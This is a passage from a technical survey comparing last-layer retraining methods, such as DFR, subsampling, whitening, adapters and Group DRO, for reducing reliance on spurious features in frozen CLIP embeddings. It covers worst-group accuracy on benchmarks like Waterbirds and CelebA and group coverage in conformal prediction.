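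The same pattern can appear in less extreme data. Sagawa and colleagues trained loss-weighted logistic regressions on Waterbirds, using random nonlinear projections of features from a frozen ResNet-18. This is close to the CLIP setting because they didn't train the encoder on the task. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 projections, when the head could not fit all the training images, but at most 57.6% once it could. When they subsampled the data instead of weighting the loss, adding projections improved worst-group accuracy.

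These results help explain why upsampling did so much worse than DFR in the 2022 experiments, but they describe a limit that real training may never reach. Hill and colleagues found that retrained heads approach the maximum-margin classifier extremely slowly, and that the smallest margin poorly predicts group accuracy. A tuned penalty also stops the head well short of the limit. Loss weighting with a sufficiently strong penalty is therefore a reasonable option for CLIP embeddings. Another option is a loss that falls off as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. With such a loss, a weight rescales the margin instead of shifting it by a constant, so the weight still has an effect when margins are large.

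### Why the tails of the data matter

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give a geometric explanation that doesn't need noise coordinates. They assume that all four groups have the same spherically symmetric distribution around different means, with core shift $\mu$ and spurious shift $\psi$, and that a linear boundary separates the two classes in the training data. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the outermost points of each class, and these tend to lie further from the group mean in larger samples. The largest of 3,498 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.3 for 56 draws.

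Let $R(n)$ be this typical reach for a group of $n$ images. If

$$R(n_{\text{maj}})-R(n_{\text{min}})\ge 2\lVert\psi\rVert$$

plus a small allowance for chance, the minority group lies inside the region that the majority group of the same class already covers. It then has no influence on the boundary. The theorem states that, as the majority groups grow, ERM converges to the head that would be best if the minority groups didn't exist, and that subsampling has a lower worst-group error with high probability. If the noise is bounded, as in a uniform distribution, large and small groups eventually reach the same edge. ERM then converges to the core-only head by itself, and subsampling has no advantage in the limit.

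The theorem correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. For normal noise and groups of 3,498 and 56 examples, its condition holds only if the two background means are less than about 1.3 standard deviations apart. The classes must also be separable, which requires a core feature that predicts the class almost perfectly on its own. Under those conditions, both heads would be more than 99.9% accurate on every group, so the theorem cannot explain gaps of tens of percentage points.

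The experiments in the same paper are more persuasive. Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced the features of fine-tuned ResNet-50s to their first four principal components, the four directions along which they vary most. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA, gains about as large as those with all 2,048 features. A head with only four dimensions can memorise almost no individual images, so the benefit of balancing doesn't depend on having spare dimensions. The incentive in the two-feature model explains these results more simply.

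### What subsampling costs

Discarding images makes the head noisier. Stromberg and colleagues found that results varied significantly more between runs with subsampling than with loss weighting, even though the two are equivalent with unlimited data.

The two-feature model can be extended to give a rough idea of the cost. Suppose that the embedding has $d$ coordinates with independent noise of standard deviation $s_c$, and that only one of them carries the core feature. Take a simple head whose weights are half the difference between the two class means in a balanced set of $N$ images. Sampling error gives every useless coordinate a small random weight, and together these weights lower the accuracy to about

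$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{s_c\sqrt{1+s_c^2\,d/N}}\right)$$

With $s_c=1$ and $d=768$, the predicted accuracy is 68% for 224 images (the size of the balanced set from the Waterbirds training set), 74% for 532 (Waterbirds validation set) and 83% for 5,548 (CelebA training set), compared with a ceiling of 84%. A penalty that removes useless coordinates should recover some of the lost accuracy, which is consistent with the $\ell_1$ penalty helping DFR most on Waterbirds.

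*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) proved that in some settings, no method can use the discarded images to reduce worst-case excess risk by more than a constant factor. Excess risk is the error rate on balanced test data minus the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve. A method is minimax optimal if its excess risk on the hardest allowed distribution is as low as possible, here up to a constant factor.

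Their proofs use a single feature between 0 and 1. In the version with imbalanced classes, the density of each class must be Lipschitz, meaning that it cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Every method then has an excess risk of at least

$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}}$$

on some allowed distribution, however large the majority class is. Even perfect knowledge of the majority class doesn't help beyond this, because the classifier still has to know where the minority class is denser. Subsampling followed by a majority vote within small intervals achieves the same rate, up to a constant. To halve the excess risk at this rate, one needs eight times as many minority examples.

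A second theorem covers two groups with different distributions of $x$ but the same probability of each label given $x$. Now the overlap $\tau$ between the groups matters. It runs from 0 for groups with nothing in common to 1 for identical groups. The lower bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\text{min}}(2-\tau)+n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}$$

If $\tau$ is much smaller than $n_{\text{min}}/n_{\text{maj}}$, the majority images contribute almost nothing and subsampling is again optimal. With more overlap, the majority images could help, and the theorem does not rule out a method better than subsampling.

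Neither theorem quite describes Waterbirds. Balancing its four groups changes how often each bird appears with each background, and therefore the probability of the label given the image, which the second theorem holds fixed. The rates also assume nothing about the data except smoothness. In $d$ dimensions the usual rate for Lipschitz problems is $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, so with 768 dimensions, more data brings practically no improvement. Linear heads do much better when classes differ along a simple direction, so the theorems are more useful as a caution about general-purpose methods than as a prediction for CLIP.

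The available experiments mostly support the warning. Chatterji and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. Adding dogs raised accuracy by about six points, while adding cats helped little or not at all. They also collected earlier results comparing subsampling with the best alternative method. Subsampling matched or nearly matched it on two standard image benchmarks, Waterbirds (89.1% against 87.6%) and CelebA (85.6% against 86.9%), but did worse on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs (68.9% against 78.0%).

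### Whitening the embeddings

If the head relies on the background partly because of the embedding's geometry, changing that geometry might help without group labels. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes whitening the embeddings before fitting the head. Whitening centres the data, rotates it onto its principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. DFR already standardises the embeddings, which rescales the original coordinates but leaves the correlations between them.

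The argument starts from the length of the weight vector, which both the maximum-margin classifier and an $\ell_2$ penalty try to keep small. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the data along principal component $k$, and let $v_k$ be the head's weight on that component after whitening. In terms of these weights, the squared length of the original weight vector is

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

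A head therefore needs only a small weight to use a component with high variance. If backgrounds account for a lot of the variation between images, the head can use them with small weights too. Whitening removes this advantage by setting every $\lambda_k$ to 1.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on heads that they balanced by class but not by group. On Waterbirds with a fine-tuned ResNet-50, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 over standardised ones, so standardising lowered it by about ten points. Whitening also significantly improved it on CelebA. Results with a vision transformer were similar, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA. They fine-tuned all these encoders on the task and did not test CLIP.

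On MultiNLI, whitening shifted the head towards components with lower variance but did not significantly change worst-group accuracy. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is a negation word such as "not". Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a head may need it to judge the sentences correctly. Whitening can only help if the original geometry makes the head favour the misleading feature.

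The paper's theorem shows another limit of whitening. For a two-feature model with more noise coordinates than images, the core and spurious weights after whitening converge to the least-squares solution for the unbalanced data, which has the same direction as the linear discriminant at the start of this section. With 90% agreement and noise of 0.1 in both features, the spurious weight is only 2% of the core weight when the features have the same scale. But with $p=0.95$, $s_c=1$ and $s_s=0.3$, the same derivation gives a spurious-to-core weight ratio of 3.21, so the head would still rely mainly on the background. Whitening removes the advantage of high-variance features, but the correlation still favors using the background until the groups are balanced.

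Adding whitening to DFR improved results on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The Waterbirds gain comes from a version of the dataset whose skewed validation set contains only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced set had 52 images. The gain may not carry over to the usual balanced sets of 532 images.

Plain whitening failed badly in simulations when the number of noise dimensions was close to the number of examples, because it magnified directions in which the sample happened to vary little. The balanced CelebA set is close to that point, with 728 images and 768-dimensional CLIP embeddings. Holstege and colleagues avoid the problem with a shrinkage estimator, which corrects the estimated variances before whitening divides by them. For CLIP, one could also estimate the covariance from the full training set, because this requires no group labels.

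### Doubtful assumptions for CLIP

The noise in CLIP embeddings is unlikely to be Gaussian, because "waterbird" covers gulls, ducks and many other species, which may form separate clusters. Non-Gaussian noise would not change the weights in the two-feature model, since the linear discriminant depends only on means and covariances, but the model's accuracies would no longer hold. Groups may also differ in how much they vary, so a head that minimises the average loss over balanced groups could still do much worse on the most varied group.

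Independence between the core and spurious features is even more doubtful, since nothing in CLIP's training encourages it to represent ducks and ponds separately. Suppose the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.5, with $s_c=1$ and $s_s=0.3$ as before. On balanced data, the linear discriminant gives the background a weight of −0.14 relative to the bird, because subtracting some of the spurious feature cancels part of the noise in the core feature. Accuracy becomes 81% on matching images and 88% on mismatched ones. A head that ignored the background would get 84% on both, so even perfect balance doesn't guarantee the best worst-group accuracy.

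Scaling embeddings to unit length also makes the core signal, the part that describes the bird, depend on the background. A striking background lengthens the raw embedding, so dividing by the length shrinks the core signal. That signal would then be weaker in some groups than in others, which violates the assumption that changing the background shifts every embedding by the same amount.

Unit length also bounds every coordinate, so CLIP formally falls among the bounded distributions for which Chaudhuri and colleagues predict no lasting benefit from subsampling. The prediction matters little in practice. In 768 dimensions, a typical coordinate of a unit vector is about 0.04, so even the most extreme of several thousand images may be far from the bound of 1. At realistic sample sizes, the tails could look much like those of a normal distribution.

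## Experiments comparing heads on the same CLIP features

Two studies have trained several heads on CLIP's embeddings of the same benchmarks, and their DFR results conflict. With a large CLIP encoder, Zhang and Ré measured a worst-group accuracy of at most 65.9% for DFR on Waterbirds, no better than an ERM probe. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* reports 89.7% with almost the same encoder. Most of the difference probably comes from how each study built its balanced data.

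### How each study trained its heads

Zhang and Ré embedded every image once and trained all their heads on the stored embeddings, which they took after the final projection. They assumed the training set had no group labels, but used a group-labelled validation set to choose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point. They also chose the wording of the zero-shot prompts by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Their results are means over three runs.

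Without group labels for training, the researchers had to infer the groups for DFR. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they compressed the embeddings with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and split them into two clusters. They treated each cluster as a predicted class, and used the images whose predicted class differed from their label as the minority groups. They then balanced these inferred groups by subsampling or upsampling and trained the linear probe on the result.

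You and colleagues used ViT-L/14@336px, a version of the same encoder fine-tuned on larger images. According to their appendix, every method in the comparison trains only the visual projection, and none fits a new two-class head. With two classes, this differs less from DFR than it seems. Let $v$ be the embedding before the projection and $P$ the projection matrix. If the text embeddings $\hat w_1$ and $\hat w_2$ stay fixed as the class weights, the prediction depends only on the sign of

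$$(\hat w_1-\hat w_2)\cdot Pv=\big(P^{\top}(\hat w_1-\hat w_2)\big)\cdot v$$

Rescaling $Pv$ to length 1 doesn't change the sign, so retraining $P$ amounts to choosing a new linear boundary on $v$, without a bias term. The main difference is that training starts from CLIP's own projection, which gives the zero-shot classifier. The learning rate of 0.00001 may keep it fairly close to that start. The argument probably doesn't hold for CLIP's ResNet-50, where the retrained layer takes a 2,048 × 7 × 7 feature map as input and appears to be CLIP's attention pooling, which is not linear.

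You et al. list DFR and Group DRO among the methods that require group annotations, and contrastive adapters among those that don't. They do not state whether DFR's balanced images came from the training set or the validation set. They trained all methods for 100 epochs with the same learning rate and, for each method, kept the model from the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

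Two studies from 2026 used other CLIP encoders. Octadion and colleagues used the smaller ViT-B/32, which has 512-dimensional embeddings. They pooled the standard validation and test sets, fitted DFR with true group labels on a quarter of the images and evaluated all heads on the rest. They fixed the penalty strength in advance and did not tune DFR. In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues used the larger ViT-H and compared an ERM probe with a method that needs no group labels for training. The method finds the validation images with the highest loss in each class, then alters some training embeddings so that a head trained on them does better on those images. They did not run DFR on CLIP.

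### The results

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, in per cent. "Inferred" and "true" describe the groups that a head used in training.

| Study and encoder | Head | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré, ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 | – | – |
| | ERM probe | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 | – | – |
| | Zero-shot and ERM probe mixed | 65.9 / 97.6 | 80.0 / 87.4 | – | – |
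| | DFR, subsampling (inferred) | 51.9 / 95.7 | 76.3 / 92.1 | – | – |
| | DFR, upsampling (inferred) | 65.9 / 96.1 | 83.7 / 91.2 | – | – |
| | ERM adapter | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.7 / 94.2 | – | – |
| | Contrastive adapter | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 | – | – |
| Zhang and Ré, ResNet-50 | Zero-shot | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 | – | – |
| | ERM probe | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | – | – |
| | Zero-shot and ERM probe mixed | 49.8 / 91.0 | 85.6 / 88.6 | – | – |
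| | DFR, subsampling (inferred) | 63.9 / 91.8 | 76.9 / 92.5 | – | – |
| | DFR, upsampling (inferred) | 51.3 / 92.4 | 89.6 / 91.8 | – | – |
| | ERM adapter | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 | – | – |
| | Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | – | – |
| *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, ViT-L/14@336px | Zero-shot | 54.4 / 93.5 | 70.6 / 85.0 | 0.0 / 90.0 | 89.3 / 97.1 |
| | ERM | 57.9 / 97.6 | 23.3 / 94.3 | 14.1 / 90.5 | 89.2 / 97.4 |
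| | DFR (true) | 89.7 / 97.8 | 85.6 / 90.8 | 68.1 / 76.6 | 92.3 / 97.0 |
| | Group DRO (true) | 90.8 / 96.4 | 88.3 / 91.2 | 67.0 / 73.5 | 93.9 / 97.4 |
| | Contrastive adapter | 86.1 / 95.5 | 76.1 / 93.1 | 49.6 / 72.0 | 91.3 / 93.4 |
| *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, ResNet-50 | Zero-shot | 44.9 / 90.8 | 65.8 / 80.7 | 0.0 / 80.4 | 79.5 / 91.7 |
| | ERM | 45.6 / 94.1 | 52.8 / 93.9 | 18.5 / 90.0 | 73.9 / 90.1 |
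| | DFR (true) | 73.2 / 83.8 | 82.2 / 91.6 | 60.6 / 75.0 | 83.1 / 88.3 |
| | Group DRO (true) | 75.1 / 83.8 | 84.1 / 89.5 | 68.3 / 75.0 | 83.2 / 87.3 |
| | Contrastive adapter | 69.9 / 70.5 | 64.0 / 90.2 | 42.8 / 59.1 | 77.9 / 85.5 |
| Octadion and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | DFR (true) | 83.8 / – | – | – | – |
| | Last-layer Group DRO (true) | – | 90.5 / – | – | – |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues, ViT-H | ERM probe | 68.4 / 89.4 | 50.0 / 74.5 (altered set) | – | – |
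| | HSFM | 80.5 / 94.1 | 81.0 / 89.8 (altered set) | – | – |

The Waterbirds averages in the first two studies are comparable, although You and colleagues describe theirs as a mean over classes. Their ERM model classifies 57.9% of its worst group correctly. If that group is waterbirds on land, the mean over the two classes could be at most 89.5%, and accuracy over the balanced test images at most 95.3%. The reported average of 97.6% is possible only if each group is weighted by its share of the training set. The same reasoning applies to Zhang and Ré's ERM probe.

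Their ResNet-50 figures for Waterbirds are less reliable because their main results and appendix disagree. The table above uses the main results, but the appendix swaps the two DFR scores and gives a zero-shot accuracy of 49.8% instead of 36.6%. Zero-shot scores on Waterbirds also vary a lot between studies. The two large encoders differ mainly in image size, yet one study reports 25.7% for one and another reports 54.4% for the other, perhaps because of the prompts. Gains "over zero-shot" are therefore hard to compare between papers.

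With true groups and the large encoder, DFR raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 32 points on Waterbirds, 62 on CelebA and 54 on CheXpert. The drop in average accuracy ranged from zero on Waterbirds to 14 points on CheXpert. The ERM model's average accuracy of 90.5% on CheXpert is about what a model would get by labelling every patient ill. DFR's worst-group accuracy on CheXpert is still low, at 68.1%, for reasons explained in the next section.

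The gain on MetaShift is only a few photographs. The scores for ERM, DFR and Group DRO correspond to 58, 60 and 61 correct answers on the 65 test photographs of cats outdoors. With the ResNet-50, DFR leads ERM by six photographs.

### Why the DFR results conflict

The two studies differ in image size, in the layer they retrain and in how they train it. These differences don't seem to explain the conflict, because they should also have made the other methods do much better in the second study. On Waterbirds, ERM instead fell from 65.9% to 57.9% and the contrastive adapter from 86.9% to 86.1%. DFR rose by 24 or 38 points, depending on the variant, and it is the only one of the three methods whose access to group labels changed.

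Bad guesses about groups can easily cause a gap of this size. Suppose the clusters match the background for 90% of the training images. About 106 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would then be in the wrong cluster and count as minority images, outnumbering the 50 waterbirds on land that the clusters identify correctly. After balancing, only about 16% of the waterbirds would be on land instead of half, so the background would still predict the bird type well. Zhang and Ré do not report how well their clusters matched the true groups.

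Their Waterbirds result is therefore a test of DFR combined with one way of guessing groups. Octadion and colleagues provide some independent support for this reading, because their DFR head reached 83.8% using true groups and a much smaller encoder.

On CelebA, the inferred groups worked far better. With the large encoder, upsampling them gave 83.7%, against 85.6% for DFR with true groups, a difference of about three photographs of blond men. With the ResNet-50, the inferred groups did better than the true ones, at 89.6% against 82.2%. True labels should not make a head worse, so the training settings in the second study were probably poor for the ResNet-50. Such settings alone can cause differences of several points between the studies.

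### Balanced heads against adapters

In *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, DFR beat the contrastive adapter on every dataset with both encoders. But the adapters did much worse there than in Zhang and Ré's original experiments. Their worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 76.1% instead of 84.6% with the large encoder, and 64.0% instead of 90.0% with the ResNet-50. Zhang and Ré used a learning rate 100 times higher, so the later adapters may have been undertrained.

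Comparing the best reported figure for each method is fairer, although it mixes two sets of training conditions. With the large encoder, DFR leads by 2.8 points on Waterbirds and by one point on CelebA, or about two photographs. With the ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter leads by 10.5 points on Waterbirds but by only 0.4 on CelebA, where DFR's best score comes from inferred groups. So only the ResNet-50 result on Waterbirds gives a clear reason to prefer the adapter on accuracy. Better training might narrow that gap, because DFR's best score there comes from the study whose settings seem to have suited the ResNet-50 poorly.

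Much of the adapter's advantage over an ERM probe comes from its contrastive loss, which pulls together images of the same class that lie far apart, rather than from its nonlinearity alone. When Zhang and Ré removed this loss but still upsampled the images that the initial predictions got wrong, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.9% to 75.1%, slightly below that of the ordinary ERM adapter.

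You et al. proposed a contrastive method that works on the projection itself. It takes the images that an ERM-tuned CLIP misclassifies and moves each towards the centre of its class. Without group labels for training, it reached 88.2% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA with the large encoder, within about 1.5 points of DFR on both.

Group DRO had a higher worst-group accuracy than DFR in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder, but usually by less than three points. Its largest lead was 7.7 points, on CheXpert with the ResNet-50. In the CelebA experiments by Octadion and colleagues, last-layer Group DRO averaged 90.5% on CLIP, and every DFR run reached at least 80%. They don't report the worst-group accuracy of ERM on CLIP, but its overall accuracy was only 67.7% on a resampled set in which 47.5% of the images were of blond men, so it must have classified roughly 35% of the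 blond men correctly.

Another rough comparison between DFR and the contrastive adapter uses the same encoder, ViT-B/32. On Waterbirds, the adapter that Zhang and Ré trained reached 80.7%, three points below the DFR head. The two studies evaluated on different images, so the gap may not reflect a real difference between the methods.

### Mixing two heads that fail in opposite ways

On CelebA, Zhang and Ré tested WiSE-FT, a method that averages the zero-shot head and the ERM probe with a weight chosen on validation data. The zero-shot head alone had a worst-group accuracy of 62.1%, and the ERM probe alone had 28.3%. The weighted average reached 80.0%, which is surprising because the method uses no balanced data.

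The average accuracies suggest why. The zero-shot head was right on only 71.9% of images, and blond people make up less than 15% of the dataset. Even if it misclassified every blond person, it must also have labelled at least 15% of the others blond. The ERM probe makes the opposite error, labelling most blond men as not blond. A mixture can put the boundary between these extremes, so part of the problem on CelebA may be where the boundary lies rather than how strongly the head relies on gender.

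On Waterbirds, however, the best mixture had exactly the same scores as the ERM probe, which suggests that the weight chosen for the zero-shot head on the validation data was zero. Including the background in the prompts ("a waterbird on a land background") hardly helped either, with a worst-group accuracy of 27.4%. On CelebA, prompts that described the groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.4%.

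### Larger and newer encoders

Worst-group accuracy was also low with a larger encoder. On Waterbirds, the ERM probe that Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained on CLIP ViT-H had a worst-group accuracy of 68.4%, close to the 65.9% for ViT-L/14. Their method raised it to 80.5%. Their CelebA results come from an altered dataset with 5,000 training images each of blond women and non-blond men, and 100 each of blond men and non-blond women. The test set has 100 images per group, so the rise in worst-group accuracy from 50% to 81% means 31 more images were classified correctly, if the worst group stayed the same.

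Octadion and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a newer encoder trained on images without captions or labels. With DINOv2, DFR reached 94.9% on Waterbirds, eleven points higher than with CLIP ViT-B/32. On CelebA, the best head reached 84.6%, six points lower than with CLIP. An ERM head on DINOv2 already reached about 84% on Waterbirds but only 20% on CelebA. A good result for one encoder on one benchmark therefore doesn't reliably show whether balancing is needed with other encoders or on other benchmarks.

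### Prediction sets that miss the worst group

A user may want more than a single label from a classifier. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It starts with a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ looks wrong for image $x$. One simple choice is 1 minus the predicted probability of $y$. On a separate calibration set, the user finds the threshold $\hat q$ that 90% of the true labels' scores do not exceed. The set for a new image is then

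$$C(x)=\{\,y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\,\}$$

Coverage is the share of images whose prediction set contains the true label. The method guarantees coverage of about 90% over all images but does not guarantee it for any one group. Octadion and colleagues found that, with an ERM head on CLIP embeddings of Waterbirds, the sets contained the true label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land.

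Their analysis explains how this can happen. Let $\pi$ be the worst group's share of the data, $F_w(\hat q)$ its coverage and $F_r(\hat q)$ the coverage of everyone else. Since the overall coverage is 0.9,

$$0.9-F_w(\hat q)=(1-\pi)\,[F_r(\hat q)-F_w(\hat q)]$$

In these experiments, waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the calibration data. If their coverage is 51%, the other groups need only 91% coverage to bring the total to 90%, so a small group's coverage can fall far below the target with almost no effect on the shared threshold.

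The remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each group. For each candidate label, the user applies the threshold of the group the image would belong to if that label were true. With the same ERM head, this raised worst-group coverage from 51% to 85%. The remaining shortfall is mostly a statistical artefact, because the lowest of four noisy estimates tends to lie below their mean. In a simulation, exactly valid thresholds gave a worst-group coverage of 87%.

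Octadion and colleagues conclude that the choice of thresholds matters much more than the training method. With CLIP features on Waterbirds, worst-group coverage varied across heads by 36 points under a shared threshold but by only two under per-group thresholds. This is good evidence that per-group thresholds protect coverage even when the head is poor.

Retraining may also be able to repair coverage. With the shared threshold, the DFR head had a worst-group coverage of 85.0%, almost the same as the ERM head's 85.4% with per-group thresholds. In all eight combinations of encoder and dataset, the best retrained head with a shared threshold came within two points of the ERM head with per-group thresholds. The paper's title, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, fits the comparison across all heads better than the comparison with the best retrained head.

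Per-group thresholds also don't change the predicted labels. Much of the extra coverage comes from sets that contain both "waterbird" and "landbird", which always include the correct label but don't identify it. For the ERM head on CLIP, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. With only two classes, at least 28% of these sets must have contained both. The best retrained head's sets averaged 1.16 labels, so retraining still has a practical benefit after the thresholds have fixed the coverage.

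Per-group thresholds also require the spurious attribute of each new image. Octadion and colleagues predicted it with a logistic regression on the same embeddings. On Waterbirds with CLIP, using predicted instead of true groups changed coverage by at most two points for four of the five heads, and by five points for ERM. On CelebA the attribute is a person's gender, and they recommend predicting it only in internal audits or where the operator already lawfully holds the information.

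Their CelebA coverage results are poor evidence about ordinary photographs. They resampled the data so that hair colour and gender agreed in 95% of cases, but they coded "blond" to match "male", which reverses the real pattern. Blond men became 47.5% of the calibration data, with 7,095 draws from about 140 different photographs, compared with less than 1% of the original dataset. With a shared threshold, the ERM head's worst group had 82% coverage in the resampled data. Coverage for blond men would probably be lower in the natural mix, where they hardly affect the threshold.

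### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The heads within each study share a frozen encoder, so differences in their results come from everything else about the training, such as the learning rate and the amount of data, and not from better image features. Only large gaps that recur across studies can support a general ranking.

Random variation is also hard to judge. Zhang and Ré averaged three runs, and Octadion and colleagues used five for the accuracies above. The CelebA scores of You and colleagues for ERM, DFR, Group DRO and the contrastive adapter with the large encoder probably come from single runs. Each score matches a whole number of correct answers on 180 images of blond men, which would be unlikely for averages over several runs.

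On CelebA, Group DRO classified 159 of the 180 blond men in the test set correctly, and DFR classified 154. Even if the two heads disagreed on only five photographs and Group DRO was right every time, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. ERM classified only 42 correctly, so its deficit is clearly real. Further runs would reduce the variation from training but not the uncertainty from testing on only 180 men.

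Every study in these CLIP comparisons except that of Octadion and colleagues tuned or selected its heads on validation data. The first two studies used worst-group accuracy for this, which requires group labels. Their ERM results are therefore better than a user could expect without group labels, and the contrastive adapters also depend on those labels. A user with a group-labelled validation set could fit DFR to it directly, but Zhang and Ré excluded that option by limiting training to data without group labels.

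The evidence also covers few tasks. Waterbirds and CelebA appear in all four studies, and all the results above are for two-class problems. A retrained projection is equivalent to a linear head only when there are two classes. With more classes, the projection has to move several boundaries at once, and these experiments don't show how well that works.

### What a CelebA gain says about gender bias

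Most of the gender bias that DFR reduced on CelebA came from the ERM training, not from CLIP. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 23.3% to 85.6%, but the zero-shot classifier had 70.6% without any training on CelebA. Compared with the zero-shot classifier, DFR gained 15 points, or 27 photographs if blond men were the worst group in both cases.

Some of those 15 points may also have little to do with gender. A head can improve its worst-group accuracy by shifting its boundary to label more or fewer people blond, while still treating men and women as differently as before. A better test would compare accuracy on blond men with accuracy on blond women, and accuracy on non-blond men with accuracy on non-blond women. The worst-group and average accuracies in these studies do not provide that comparison.

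Octadion and colleagues point out that CelebA's "Male" attribute is a binary annotation that other people made from photographs, not a record of how the celebrities describe themselves. A gain on CelebA can therefore support the narrower claim that a new hair-colour classifier makes fewer mistakes on people annotated as blond men.

An experiment that compares heads on the same CLIP features cannot show that CLIP itself has become less biased, because the encoder has not changed. A logistic regression on the frozen CLIP embeddings recovers the "Male" label almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen man above a randomly chosen woman, is 0.999. Any other head trained on the same embeddings can still use that information.

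## Whether CLIP features contain enough of the core signal

CLIP's embeddings encode a person's annotated gender almost perfectly, but a hair-colour classifier depends on whether they also encode enough about hair colour, the core feature. "Enough" can mean three things here. The core feature is *present* if some classifier, however complex, can recover it from the embedding. It is *linearly readable* if a linear head can recover it. It is *findable* if a head fitted to the available balanced images, often only a few hundred, performs nearly as well as the best possible linear head.

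DFR can learn the core signal from the available images only if a linear classifier can read it from the CLIP features, which requires the features to contain it. A DFR head with high worst-group accuracy therefore supports all three claims for that dataset: the signal is present, linearly readable, and learnable from the available images. Low worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret because there may be too few images, the signal may need a nonlinear classifier, or the encoder may have discarded it.

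Fitting the head to a much larger balanced dataset is one way to tell whether poor accuracy comes from too few training images or from a core feature that a linear head can't read. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) does this with the Waterbirds test set, split into five parts of 1,000 images for cross-validation. This gives each head about 4,000 training images with balanced backgrounds, compared with 532 for DFR. The paper treats the average worst-group accuracy as an upper bound for linear heads, although it notes that other training methods can find better linear heads. It covers three encoders, but not CLIP.

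CLIP features can contain information that a linear probe has trouble using. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that removing one class of features from CLIP's patch embeddings (the vectors for small regions of an image) improved linear probes, even though the removed features may have held useful information.

### Evidence from earlier encoders

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a more extreme version of the background-removal experiment described earlier. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds without any minority images, so the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images with grey backgrounds. The network started from ImageNet weights, so some of its bird features may have come from pretraining.

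Removing the background is an imperfect test because a blank area can be a cue. Kirichenko and colleagues illustrate this with images that have a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, as the spurious feature, and a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. If the top half is blacked out, a network may treat it as a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0. They therefore preferred decoding, which leaves the images intact and, like DFR, fits a logistic regression to the network's features on group-balanced data. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, decoding predicted the class of the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone.

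A control experiment is closer to CLIP's situation because it used features learned for a different purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on the digits 0 and 1, then fitted a new head to classify the bottom half of the combined images. The head was 92.5% accurate at telling 7s from 9s and 92.1% at telling coats from dresses, but only 61.4% at telling cars from trucks. General features can therefore support an unrelated task, but only if that task needs similar features.

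The usefulness of frozen ImageNet features also depends on the task. With a balanced head, they reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds but only 73.1% on CelebA. They were a poor fit for hair colour, the CelebA target. The task's difficulty alone doesn't explain the low score, because a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA from random weights reached 85.0% with a balanced head.

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned the whole ImageNet network on the balanced validation set, which comes close to comparing a new head with a new encoder on the same labels. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning the encoder added only 0.6 points over training a new head on frozen features, but on CelebA it added 11.3. This suggests that a new head could already identify the birds from the frozen features, while hair colour was either hard to read from them or hard to learn from so few examples. The CelebA head had far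 more features than images, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

### What image-text pretraining adds

CLIP seems to have closed much of the gap on CelebA. The best DFR results with CLIP's ResNet-50 were about 9 points higher than with the frozen ImageNet network when using true groups, and 16 points higher when using inferred groups. Captions that mention hair are a plausible reason, but CLIP also trained on hundreds of times as many images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions.

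On Waterbirds there was less room for improvement, because dozens of ImageNet's categories are kinds of bird. The clearest CLIP result is in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026), which compared heads on a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, an open collection of web images and captions. An ERM probe had a worst-group accuracy of 61.6%, while DFR reached 91.3%. With SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model with a different training loss, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 67.4% to 92.2%.

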